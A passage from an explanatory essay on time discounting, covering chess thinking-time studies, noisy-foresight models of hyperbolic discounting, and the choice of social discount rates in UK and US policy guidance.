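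The paper calls the models' discounting irrational but accepts that there is no agreed rational rate for money. A high k implies large losses on long investments. An agent with k = 0.2 a year values $1,000 in 50 years at about $91 today, but $91 invested at 5% a year would grow to about $1,040 in that time. A high rate alone doesn't make an agent inconsistent, though, since an exponential agent can be just as impatient.

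These results also come from 2024 models and may be weak evidence about current ones. A hyperbolic fit to answers from separate questions shows only the first of Dasgupta and Maskin's two meanings. To test whether a model breaks its own plans, a researcher would have to let it choose the later reward, keep that plan in its memory, and offer it the choice again when the earlier reward became available.

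## How far ahead do people plan, and can limited foresight look like impatience?

A person who turns down 15 next month for 10 today may care less about next month, or she may care just as much but have only a vague idea of what the 15 will be worth to her then. A discount curve fitted to her choices looks the same in both cases. Knowing how people use their limited time for simulating the future helps to tell the two cases apart.

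### Thinking time in online chess

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used a strong chess program, Stockfish, to estimate how much thinking would help in positions from 12.49 million games on the website Lichess. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish picks after looking one move ahead with the best move according to a search 15 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The *benefit of computation* is how much the deeper search raises the chance of winning, so it is zero if both searches pick the same move.

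At all 11 time limits, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games with 60 seconds per player and by about 6.7 seconds in games with 600. Both increases are about 1.1% of the player's starting time.

Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they think, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit, as in the formula for the value of computation. This predicted thinking time better. It predicted thinking time even in positions where the deeper search only confirmed the first choice. Thinking didn't help there, but a player couldn't have known that in advance if several moves looked about equally good.

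Russek and colleagues also measured how much players' chance of winning falls as thinking uses up their clock time. Given this loss, the best policy is to think longer when thinking brings a larger benefit, though less than proportionally, and players' average times followed this pattern. But players adjusted less to the time left on their clocks than the best policy would require. They moved most slowly in the middle of their clock time and faster at the beginning and end.

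The relationship is reliable but weak. Within a game, the correlation between a player's thinking time and the benefit of thinking was about 0.1 to 0.2, and modestly higher for stronger players. The true relationship may be stronger, since Stockfish is an imperfect guide to what a person would find by thinking. The study also can't show how players decide when to think. They might estimate the benefit or just slow down when many pieces are under attack.

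In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues studied two common positions, with more than 12,000 moves in each. In one, the obvious move was already the best. In the other, deeper search raised the chance of winning by about 0.15. Players thought for longer when they had longer time limits, and their thinking time rose much faster with the limit in the second position. Their moves improved only in that position, and the improvement levelled off after the shortest time limits. Weaker players gained the most from extra time, while stronger players already found good moves in the fastest games.

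Two positions are too few to generalise from, since each may have its own peculiarities. Players also chose their own time limits, so the players in slow games may differ from those in fast ones.

### How many steps do people simulate?

Thinking time doesn't reveal depth. A player can spend ten seconds following one line of play a long way or checking many short ones.

Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) estimated how far ahead people plan in 4-in-a-row, a game simpler than chess, by fitting a computer model of search to their moves. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, stronger players planned further ahead, and people planned further when they had more time per move. But the extra time didn't make people play better, perhaps because they also overlooked more. Chess players with more time did find better moves, and Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that they may have been more motivated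 to win. The depths in 4-in-a-row are inferred from the moves people made, and another model of search might assign different depths to the same moves.

A choice can also take into account more of the future than a person simulates, because she can plan a few steps and use habitual values for the rest. Suppose a commuter can reach the bridge in 5 minutes or the tunnel in 8. She knows from experience that the rest of the drive takes 20 minutes from the bridge and 15 from the tunnel. She simulates only the next few streets, adds these habitual values, and takes the tunnel (23 minutes against 25). If she counted only the part she had simulated, she would take the bridge.

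Habitual values serve the same purpose as the value estimates that planning programs use at a cut-off. They are quick to use but can be out of date. If roadworks start beyond the tunnel, the commuter will keep choosing the tunnel until she hears about them or gets stuck. A researcher could test for habit by changing a distant outcome, telling people about it, and checking whether their first step changes.

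The chess data can't separate habit from planning in this way. Russek and colleagues treat thinking as all or nothing, so that a player either goes with a first impression or finds the true value of every move. They say real planning is probably more gradual. A strong player's first impression may also draw on thousands of earlier games, so a quick, good move might involve very little simulation.

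### When the simulation stops too soon

Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, model people who discount consistently but ignore everything beyond the point where their simulation ends. Suppose a cigarette is worth 3 now and −5 ten steps later. Leaving discounting aside, someone who simulates five steps values it at 3, and someone who simulates ten values it at −2. In their model, people procrastinate because the unpleasant part of the work comes first and the simulation stops before the reward.

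The model implies that people can avoid such mistakes by deliberately thinking further ahead, without binding themselves in advance. It is a theory, and Newall and Peacey present no new data, but they cite a study that asked people to continue a story about a man thinking about his future. On average, people addicted to heroin wrote about the next nine days, while similar people who weren't addicted wrote about the next 4.7 years. The gap is hard to interpret because a short horizon might lead to addiction, addiction might shorten the horizon, or people who care little about the distant future might not bother to imagine it.

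### How noisy foresight produces a hyperbolic curve

People may also simulate the distant future inaccurately. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, modeled this idea with an agent that has no pure time preference but estimates the value of payoffs less reliably the longer they are delayed.

Let u be the true value of a payoff t periods away. The derivation has four steps:

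1. Before simulating anything, the agent has a *prior*, a belief based on payoffs of this general kind. The prior has mean 0 and variance V.
2. The agent simulates the payoff and gets a result s, which equals u plus random noise. The noise averages zero and has variance N × t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. Both the prior and the noise follow the normal distribution.
3. By Bayes' rule, the agent should weight each piece of information by 1 divided by its variance. The prior mean is 0 and adds nothing to the top of the fraction, so the best estimate is

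   [s/(Nt)] / [1/(Nt) + 1/V] = s × V/(V + Nt)

4. Dividing top and bottom by V gives

   estimate = s/(1 + ct), where c = N/V

Since s equals u on average, the average estimate is u/(1 + ct). This is the hyperbolic discount function, with c in place of the usual impatience parameter. If c is 0.1, a payoff ten periods away gets a weight of 0.5. If the agent's simulations have a fifth as much noise, c is 0.02 and the weight is 0.83.

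The agent is right to shrink its estimates, because a simulation that predicts an unusually large reward is more likely to be wrong when the reward is distant than when it is near. If the agent took every simulation at face value, it would keep chasing distant rewards that turned out to be ordinary.

Suppose the agent chooses between 10 now and a payoff truly worth 15 in ten periods. With c = 0.1, its average estimate of the later payoff is 7.5, so it usually takes the 10. With c = 0.02, the average estimate is 12.5, so it usually waits. Its choices vary because its simulations vary. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10, the agent waits about 31% of the time with c = 0.1 and 75% with c = 0.02.

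Two assumptions matter a lot here. The exact hyperbolic shape depends on noise that grows in proportion to delay. To produce exponential discounting instead, the ratio of noise variance to prior variance would have to be γ⁻ᵗ − 1, which grows much faster. The prior mean of zero is more important still. With a prior mean of m, the average estimate is

m + (u − m)/(1 + ct)

so delay pulls the estimate towards m, whatever m is. If m is 12, the agent's average estimate of the payoff worth 15 is 13.5 even with c = 0.1, and it will usually wait. Noisy foresight therefore looks like impatience only when people expect typical payoffs to be worth less than the one on offer.

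This agent also reverses its plans. With c = 0.1, it values 10 in 30 periods at 2.5 on average and 15 in 40 periods at 3, so it tends to plan to wait. When the 10 becomes available, it tends to take it, because it then values the 15 at only 7.5 on average. Unlike an ordinary hyperbolic agent, it can by then judge both payoffs more accurately. It expects this improvement in advance, so it has no reason to pay for a device that locks in the plan, whereas a hyperbolic agent that foresees its own reversal does.

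### Does better foresight make people more patient?

If noisy simulation causes measured impatience, improving the simulation should reduce it. Gabaix and Laibson predict less discounting among people who have more experience with a kind of choice, more time to think or fewer distractions.

Some of the cited evidence comes from monkeys. In an abstract computer task, monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, so a reward ten seconds away lost more than 60% of its value. The same monkeys discounted very little in a foraging task with the same timing, also on a screen. A fixed time preference can't explain this difference. But the difference doesn't show that noisy simulation was the cause, because the monkeys may not have understood the abstract task.

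They also cite a programme that taught older American workers the advantages of claiming their state pension later. A year afterwards, early retirement was four percentage points lower. Still, someone with a high, fixed discount rate could respond to the same lesson if it showed that waiting paid more than they had thought.

Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, tested a more specific prediction. They assumed that the agent can make its simulations more precise with more mental effort, and that it puts more effort into larger rewards. The parameter c is then 1/(βr), where r is the size of the reward and β measures how strongly effort responds to it. With β = 1, a reward of 10 that is ten periods away gets a weight of 0.5, while a reward of 100 at the same delay gets 0.91.

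Researchers had long known that people are more patient about larger sums. Gershman and Bhui's model also implies that people should choose more consistently when the sums are large, because the same effort that reduces discounting also reduces noise. They checked this in three sets of data:

- **Explaining choices.** In an earlier experiment, 1,382 people named the sum in a month's time that they would find as good as a given sum now, and some had to justify their answers in writing. Those who did discounted less, especially with small sums, and their answers varied less. The variation was between people, though, so it mixes noise in each person's judgement with real differences in patience.
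- **Small and large sums.** An earlier questionnaire gave 1,284 Mexican students 27 choices between money now and more money later. Gershman and Bhui compared seven models of these choices and put the probability that theirs was the most common in the population above 99%.
- **More and less varied rewards.** In their own experiment, 221 people chose between $1 now and larger sums later. As predicted, the size of the reward had less effect on consistency when the rewards varied more. But a hyperbolic model with separate effects of reward size on patience and consistency fitted best, with a probability of 61%.

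These results support the link between patience and consistency better than they support the exact formula. In all three, people chose between hypothetical sums. The model also assumes the link between effort and reward size, so it doesn't fully explain why people are more patient about large sums.

Losses are harder for the theory to explain. Shrinking a delayed loss towards zero makes it look less bad, so people should want to put losses off. Yet people often dread a future loss and prefer to get it over with. Gershman and Bhui also note, without explaining why, that the effect of size can reverse for losses.

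*Cognitive Load and Discounting* (Chen, 2021), a student thesis, used losses to test Gabaix and Laibson's model. Participants made choices about gains and losses under different levels of cognitive load (other demands on their attention). They were more impatient about gains than about losses, and a higher load widened the difference, as the model predicts. If load simply made people more impulsive, it should have pushed them towards the sooner option for both gains and losses, so testing both is more informative than testing gains alone.

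Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave people tasks that need similar calculations to choices about delayed money but pay out immediately. For example, one task might be to value a payment of $100 after it shrinks by 5% ten times, which comes to about $60. People's answers showed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as their choices about real delays. The pattern was stronger when the choices were more complex, and it was associated with inconsistent choices.

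This is the clearest evidence that limited computation can look like a time preference, because nobody can be impatient about an immediate payment. But it also suggests that mistakes in calculation are enough to produce the pattern, even if people imagine the future well. It explains the shape of the curve better than its average steepness. People might make these mistakes and also care less about later rewards.

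### Do weak chess programs discount the future?

Chess programs seem to show that limited resources lead to discounting. A weak program takes a pawn and loses a rook a few moves later, or misses a sacrifice that would have won the game. It appears to prefer small, early gains to large, later ones. On a faster processor, it searches further ahead and the apparent preference disappears.

In chess, a win after fifty moves counts as much as a win after five. The weak program fails to protect the rook because it doesn't search far enough ahead to detect the threat, not because it gives less weight to later losses.

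Suppose a chess program can take a pawn worth 1 now, but doing so loses a rook worth 5 six moves later. A program that searches only four moves ahead takes the pawn because it doesn't reach the loss. A program that searches ten moves with a discount factor of γ = 0.7 also takes it, because it weights the loss at only 5 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.6. If both search twice as far, the first program leaves the pawn alone and the second still takes it. If they keep their original search depths but the piece lost is a queen worth 9, the first still takes the pawn, while the second leaves it alone because the loss now counts as about 1.06.

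Discounting can also matter when there is nothing to search. Suppose the yard robot's owner can pay 50 once for an upgrade that earns an extra 0.1 per step forever. The upgrade is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), so the owner should buy it if γ is above 0.998. A faster computer wouldn't change the answer, because the formula already includes every future step.

Limited resources don't always make an agent look impatient. A game-playing program that searches only a few moves ahead can still play for distant advantages if it estimates the value of positions well. One that overestimates its attacks may sacrifice pieces for an attack that never succeeds, and so look too patient. Resource limits cause errors about the future, and these errors look like discounting only when they lead the agent to undervalue later outcomes.

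The argument is stronger when a designer chooses to discount because resources are limited. Jiang and colleagues found that a planner with a poor model can do better by planning with a lower discount factor (the guidance discount factor) while the one used to evaluate its plans stays the same.

### Which observations could tell the explanations apart?

An agent may choose a smaller, earlier reward because it ignores the later one, forecasts it badly or cares about it less. The table shows how each kind of agent should respond to three changes, if the later reward lies beyond the first agent's horizon and the second agent has a prior mean of zero.

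| Change | Ignores the later reward | Forecasts it with noise | Cares about it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same choice many times | Same choice each time | Choices vary | Same choice each time |
| Make the later reward much larger | No change | Waits more often | Waits if the reward is large enough |
| Help the agent simulate the later reward accurately | Waits if the reward is worth it | Waits more often if the reward is worth it | No change |

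Real people make careless mistakes even when they know what they want, so some variation in their choices proves little. They may also do all three things at once.

Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes in such choices were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who knowingly cares less about the future would have less reason to follow that advice.

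Gershman and Bhui cite studies in which people became more patient after imagining how they would spend a future reward. A weakness of such experiments is that picturing a pleasant purchase may make the reward more attractive without making people's forecasts more accurate.

A better test would use a later reward that is worse than people initially expect. Suppose someone can have 7 now or wait ten periods for something she initially expects to be worth 10, though its true value to her is 6. With c = 0.1, her average estimate of the later reward is 8, so she tends to wait. With c = 0.02, it is about 6.7, so she tends to take the 7. Better foresight should make her less patient in this case, while caring more about the future would make her more patient. Gershman and Bhui assumed a prior mean of zero throughout, so they couldn't test this prediction.

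## What discount rate suits outcomes decades or centuries away?

A person can use better foresight to judge whether a later reward is worth waiting for, but foresight can't settle how much a government should spend on people who will be born in a century. Suppose a sea wall would prevent flood damage worth 1 million in today's prices, 100 years from now. That benefit is worth about 370,000 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, and about 1,150 at 7%.

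### Four reasons to discount

The wall may never prevent any damage, because people might abandon the town or invent a cheaper defence. If this risk is 1% a year, the wall has a 37% chance of still being useful after a century. The residents may also be much richer than people today, so a million would matter less to them. And if the money were invested elsewhere at 3% a year, 52,000 would grow to a million in 100 years. If the wall costs more than 52,000, the residents would be better off with the investment, as long as the money isn't spent before then.

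The remaining reason is pure time preference, which gives the benefit less weight only because it comes later. It would still apply if the wall were certain to work, the residents were no richer than people today, and no other investment paid a return.

Mixing up these reasons leads to mistakes. If an analyst has already multiplied the benefit by its 37% chance of arriving, and then adds 1% to the discount rate for the same risk, they count it twice. A risk that doesn't recur every year shouldn't go into the rate. If the wall has a 20% chance of failing during construction, the analyst should multiply every later benefit by 0.8, whether it comes in year 10 or year 100.

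### The Ramsey rule

In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save. The *Ramsey rule*, which grew out of that work, combines pure time preference with growing wealth:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

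HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the UK government's guidance on judging public projects, uses δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, so the rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%. The guidance adds 1% for catastrophes and other risks that project analyses usually leave out, for a total of 3.5%.

The wealth term can also be negative. If δ is 0.5% and η is 1, but consumption shrinks by 1% a year, r is −0.5%. A benefit in 100 years then counts for about 1.65 times as much as the same benefit now, because it goes to poorer people.

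The wealth term also doesn't suit every kind of benefit. The Treasury discounts health at only 1.5% because it holds that an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) propose dropping this special rate and letting the monetary value of health grow over time instead. The two methods give nearly the same answer. If that value grows by 2% a year and the analyst discounts at 3.5%, a health benefit 30 years away gets a weight of 0.645, compared with 0.640 under the special rate.

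The Ramsey rule doesn't include the return on other investments. This wouldn't matter in an economy that saved the right amount, because the safe return would equal r. If the return were higher, people would be better off saving more until the two were equal. Real economies may save too much or too little, so economists disagree about whether governments should use the rule or market returns.

The choice currently makes little difference to the safe rate in the UK. Freeman and Groom recommend δ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and g = 1.5%. They then subtract 0.5 percentage points because the chance of a severe economic collapse makes safe savings more valuable. This gives 1.875%, while inflation-protected government bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, depending on their maturity. Freeman and Groom settled on 2%.

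### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the *Stern Review* (2006), Nicholas Stern's report for the UK government on the economics of climate change. The *Stern Review* called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this urgency depended on an unusually low discount rate, and favoured modest cuts that would grow over time. The first two rows of the table show their usual parameters, and the other two swap their values of δ.

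| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4,700 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 63,200 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 18,000 |

Stern would pay about 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage a century from now. Pure time preference (δ) explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates, though many accounts treat it as the source of the disagreement. The rest comes from how fast they expected people to get richer and how much less they thought an extra dollar is worth to richer people.

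They also disagreed about where the numbers should come from. Stern treated δ as an ethical question, and his 0.1% stands for the chance that humanity dies out, not for impatience. Nordhaus chose parameters that matched the returns people earn on capital. He reasoned that if other investments return 5.5%, a climate policy that returns 1.4% leaves future people worse off than those investments would.

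That argument is sound if someone makes the other investment and passes the proceeds on. If the present generation skips the climate policy and spends the money on itself, people a century from now get none of the 5.5% return. A discount rate can also match the market without much pure time preference. With g = 2%, δ = 0.1% and η = 2.7 also give 5.5%, so we can't infer from market returns alone that people care less about later generations.

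### Do later people matter less?

Ramsey himself rejected pure time preference, calling it "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. He pointed out that at a rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The result is just as odd looking back, since someone in 1726 who discounted at 5% would have counted one life in her own time as equal to 2.3 million lives today.

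Nobody in the climate debate proposed a δ of 5%, but lower rates also compound over time. At 0.5%, a life a century away counts for 61% of a life today, and at 1.5% for 23%. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* supports basing the official rate on the Ramsey rule rather than market returns, but with δ set to zero. CETEx argues that any higher value favours present generations in a way that is difficult to justify morally.

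Some people defend pure time preference by appealing to special ties, but such ties don't support a constant discount rate. Most people think parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and a generation might likewise favour itself and its children over people in the distant future. Parfit accepted that such ties matter. But a person alive today has no closer tie to a stranger born in 2250 than to one born in 2350, and a constant rate of 1.5% still gives the first more than four times as much weight as the second.

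Suppose special ties lead each generation to give later ones a weight that falls at first and then levels off. Its plans then face the same reversals as a hyperbolic agent's. For example, say each generation gives itself a weight of 1 and every later generation a weight of 0.5. The first generation wants the second to give up 1 so that the third can have 1.5, because it values the loss at 0.5 and the gain at 0.75. When the second generation's turn comes, it values the loss at 1 and the gain at 0.75, so it refuses. Special ties may still justify some favouritism, but later generations can't be expected to follow a plan based on it.

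Other defenders say a democratic government should use its citizens' own trade-offs between present and future, not a philosopher's. The best reply is that people reveal those trade-offs mostly when they plan their own lives. Someone who spends her savings at 30 instead of 70 harms only herself, but a government that discounts the year 2126 harms people who had no vote. The observed rates are also doubtful evidence of what people prefer. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found a pattern similar to discounting when people valued immediate payments, so some apparent impatience may come from mistakes in arithmetic.

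Freeman and Groom considered both positions, found few good estimates of what the public prefers, and kept δ at 0.5%.

### How much would a zero rate ask people to save?

The most troublesome objection to a zero rate is that it can demand too much sacrifice from the present generation. Kenneth Arrow discussed this in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). Suppose only the present generation can invest, and each unit it gives up brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If all generations count equally, the total benefit has no limit, so the present generation should give up almost everything it has. Arrow thought morality couldn't demand this, and concluded that people may give their own generation some extra weight.

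A less extreme model leads to a similar result. If savings always earn the same return R, the best share of income to save is

(R − δ)/(ηR)

If R = 4%, Stern's values of δ = 0.1% and η = 1 imply that people should save 97.5% of their income. The economist Partha Dasgupta used this figure to criticise the *Stern Review*, since no society saves close to that much.

But the result depends heavily on the other assumptions. Raising η to 2 halves the share saved to about 49%, because it makes people less willing to sacrifice for richer successors. The assumption of a fixed return matters even more. In a standard growth model, extra capital earns less and less, and technology improves whether or not anyone saves. If 30% of income goes to the owners of capital, δ = 0 and η = 1 imply saving about 30% of income in the long run, which is more than many countries save but not absurd.

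Parfit answered more directly that if treating everyone equally would demand too much of the present generation, we can limit how much any generation must sacrifice without claiming that later people matter less. A discount rate is also a poor way to limit sacrifice because it applies equally to harms. It excuses the present generation from starving itself for the future, but it also permits that generation to leave behind dangerous waste for a small convenience. Arrow's objection is therefore a good reason to limit what the present generation owes, but a weaker reason for a positive δ.

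### Adding up an endless future

A zero rate also causes a mathematical problem if the future never ends. One unit of wellbeing per year forever adds up to infinity, as do two units per year, so the totals can't show that the second future is better. With any positive rate, the totals are finite. At 1%, the two futures are worth 101 and 202 units, counting the first year in full.

One way round this is to compare running totals and count a future as better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This handles one unit against two, but it fails if the lead keeps changing. Suppose one future brings 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and another brings 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, with both continuing to alternate between 0 and 2. The first is ahead by 1 after the first year and behind by 1 after the second, and the lead keeps switching every year forever.

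Two economists showed that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of formula. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans proved that any ranking of endless futures that meets a few plausible conditions must favour earlier benefits to some extent. One condition, for example, is that if two futures begin in the same way, removing the shared first period and moving everything else forward doesn't change which is better. In 1965, Peter Diamond proved that no numerical score for endless futures can meet all three of these conditions:

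- A future gets a higher score if it is better for one generation and worse for none.
- Swapping the wellbeing of two generations doesn't change the score.
- A tiny change in everyone's wellbeing never makes the score jump.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later showed that giving up the third condition doesn't help. So a planner who wants to assign a number to every possible endless future has to favour some generations over others or ignore some improvements.

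These theorems give defenders of discounting limited support, because they don't show that later people matter less and would allow a δ of one part in a billion as readily as 1.5%. The problem also disappears if humanity has a constant chance of dying out each year. With Stern's 0.1% a year, the expected future lasts about 1,000 years, and the totals are finite even though every generation that exists counts equally, provided that annual wellbeing doesn't grow too fast. The problem can return if the risk falls quickly enough over time, since humanity then has some chance of lasting forever.

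### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for distant years

Nobody knows what returns or growth rates will be over the next few centuries. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. He averaged the possible discount factors instead of the possible rates, much as Sozou averaged survival probabilities over unknown risks.

Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7% forever, with equal odds. A million due in 100 years is worth about 369,700 in the first case and 1,150 in the second, for an average of about 185,400. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same value. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only 19,800.

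| Years until the benefit | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate that gives the same value | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The single rate falls because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average after a century. The benefit's present value then depends almost entirely on the possibility that the rate is 1%.

The single rate falls with the horizon only if the uncertainty is about something lasting. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, the high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the single rate would stay at 3.9% for every horizon. The possible rates must also be far apart for the fall to be large. With equal odds of 2% and 4%, the single rate falls only from 3.0% for one year to 2.6% for 100 years.

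Freeman and Groom found this when they examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and too brief to make the discount rate fall much. It fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility that growth might settle into a lower long-term pattern. Even then, it fell by 0.75 percentage points over a century, much less than in the 1% and 7% example.

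Christian Gollier raised a puzzle about the averaging. One can average what 1 invested now will be worth in 100 years, instead of what a future million is worth now. If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is 435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. With this method, the rate rises with the horizon, towards the highest possible rate.

Gollier and Weitzman published a joint answer in 2010. Both calculations leave out how much people will need the money. If returns are 7% for a century, people will probably be very rich, so a large payoff in that case adds little to their wellbeing. With a correction for this, the two methods agree, and the discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens.

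A schedule of falling discount rates can also make a government reverse its plans. The Treasury's February 2026 guidance sets a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3.0% for the next 45. Suppose a project can deliver benefits worth 100 in year 31 or 103.2 in year 32. The government plans to wait, because the benefits grow by 3.2% over the extra year and the discount rate for that year is 3.0%. Ten years later, the same dates are 21 and 22 years away, the rate for the extra year is 3.5%, and the government prefers the 100.

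Like Sozou's agent, a government that follows Weitzman's reasoning can avoid reversals by updating its odds, but applying the same table of discount rates every year involves no updating. Freeman and Groom recommend reviewing the rates at least every five years, which would correct the table for new evidence about growth but wouldn't remove every reversal.

### What experts recommend

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists which rate they would use for climate policy. The average answer was about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. He treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about the right rate, which gave him a schedule that fell towards zero after several centuries. Treating the spread this way is questionable, because economists who disagree about ethics aren't forecasting the same fact, so averaging their answers is more like holding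 a vote than estimating a probability.

Moritz Drupp and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). They asked over 200 experts about pure time preference, growth, returns and the overall rate. The median recommendation for a safe long-term rate was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Most didn't simply apply the Ramsey rule to their own parameters.

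Freeman and Groom co-wrote both the study and the UK review, so the two 2% figures aren't fully independent. Still, the experts agreed far more about an acceptable rate than about the reasons for it, which helps a government that has to choose a rate.

### Official rates in the United Kingdom

In its February 2026 guidance, the Treasury lowers its 3.5% discount rate to 3.0% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. For projects lasting more than 50 years, it also asks analysts to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, a test it credits to the *Stern Review*. A million in year 100 has a present value of about 50,800 at the standard rates and 77,400 without pure time preference. The difference of 26,600 is an estimate of how much pure time preference alone reduces the present value.

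Freeman and Groom recommend discount rates of 3.0% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. Each rate is their safe rate plus 1 percentage point for risk, added because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

Pandemic preparedness helps most in a disaster, so for projects of this kind they would subtract 0.5% from the safe rate instead, giving a rate that starts at 1.5% and falls to 0.75%. The sea wall might qualify if the flood would be a national disaster, but probably not if it would only damage one town.

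They would also drop the test that leaves out pure time preference and have analysts list the undiscounted benefits for each period instead, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. This makes it easier to see who gains and when, but it no longer measures how much pure time preference reduces the value of future benefits. For anything beyond 125 years, such as dismantling nuclear power stations, they think no standard rate is reliable because small errors in the rate matter so much. A benefit 200 years away, for example, is worth 2.7 times as much at 0.5% as at 1%. They want analysts to model the effects on people's wellbeing directly.

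The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November 2026 that the government had lowered the main rate from 3.5% to 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The announcement doesn't include the new rates for later years.

### Official rates in the United States

In 2023, the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the US federal guidance on analysing regulations. According to the article *Circular A-4* (2025), the revision lowered the central discount rate from 3% to 2% and dropped the 7% rate, an estimate of the return on private capital. Analysts were to convert any effects on private investment into equivalent effects on consumption, then discount everything at the same rate.

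President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked this version in early 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. The 2003 version tells agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%. OIRA, the White House budget office's regulatory branch, also uses 7% to compare the costs and savings of different rules, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

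*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored 1992 guidance that sets a standard discount rate of 7% for public investment.

The table shows how much these rates matter for a benefit a century away.

| Rates | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|
| UK guidance of February 2026 | 50,800 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 77,800 |
| Freeman and Groom, disaster protection | 339,000 |
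| US, 2% (the 2023 central rate, held constant) | 138,000 |
| US, 3% | 52,000 |
| US, 7% | 1,150 |

The recommended UK rates for ordinary projects raise the present value of a benefit in year 100 about as much as removing pure time preference (δ) from the old rates would have, although Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%. In the US, discounting such a benefit at 3% instead of 7% makes its present value 45 times as large.

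A rate of 7% can make sense for a project that displaces private investment for a few years. Applying it over a century means assuming that the private investment would have kept earning 7% and that its owners would have reinvested all the proceeds. The 2003 circular partly addresses this problem by letting agencies add a calculation at a positive rate below 3% when a rule has important effects on future generations.

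## When should an agent act on a small probability of a distant outcome?

To decide whether to build the sea wall, a planner needs a discount rate and the probability that the wall will prevent any damage. For a distant outcome, that probability usually comes from a projection with many steps.

Errors build up over a long projection, as they do in the robot's simulations. If each step has a 90% chance of going as predicted when all the earlier steps have, the chance that the whole projection is right is about 35% for ten steps and 4% for thirty.

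The planner has to estimate the chance of each step, and errors in these estimates matter more as the chain gets longer.

| Chance of each step | Probability of ten steps | Probability of thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |

Raising the chance of each step from 0.85 to 0.95 makes a ten-step projection three times as likely and a thirty-step projection 28 times as likely. If the planner thinks the chance is the same at every step and equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the thirty-step projection has a probability of about 11%, the average of the two results. Multiplying thirty best guesses of 0.9 would give 4%.

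A single chain also describes only one way for the outcome to happen. If twenty independent routes lead to a flood and each has a 4.2% chance, the chance of a flood is about 58%. But if all twenty routes share the same first 15 steps, that chance can't be higher than 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. To estimate the probability of a flood, a planner should therefore look for other routes to it and check which steps they share, rather than only add detail to one route.

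### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, also showed that an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose 100 plans have the same true value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the highest estimate is about 2.5 units too high. With ten plans the figure is 1.54, and with three it is 0.85. The robot that picked the luckiest of 64 routes made the same kind of mistake.

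Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that an agent does not, on average, underestimate the plan it chooses. The chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best plan. That difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

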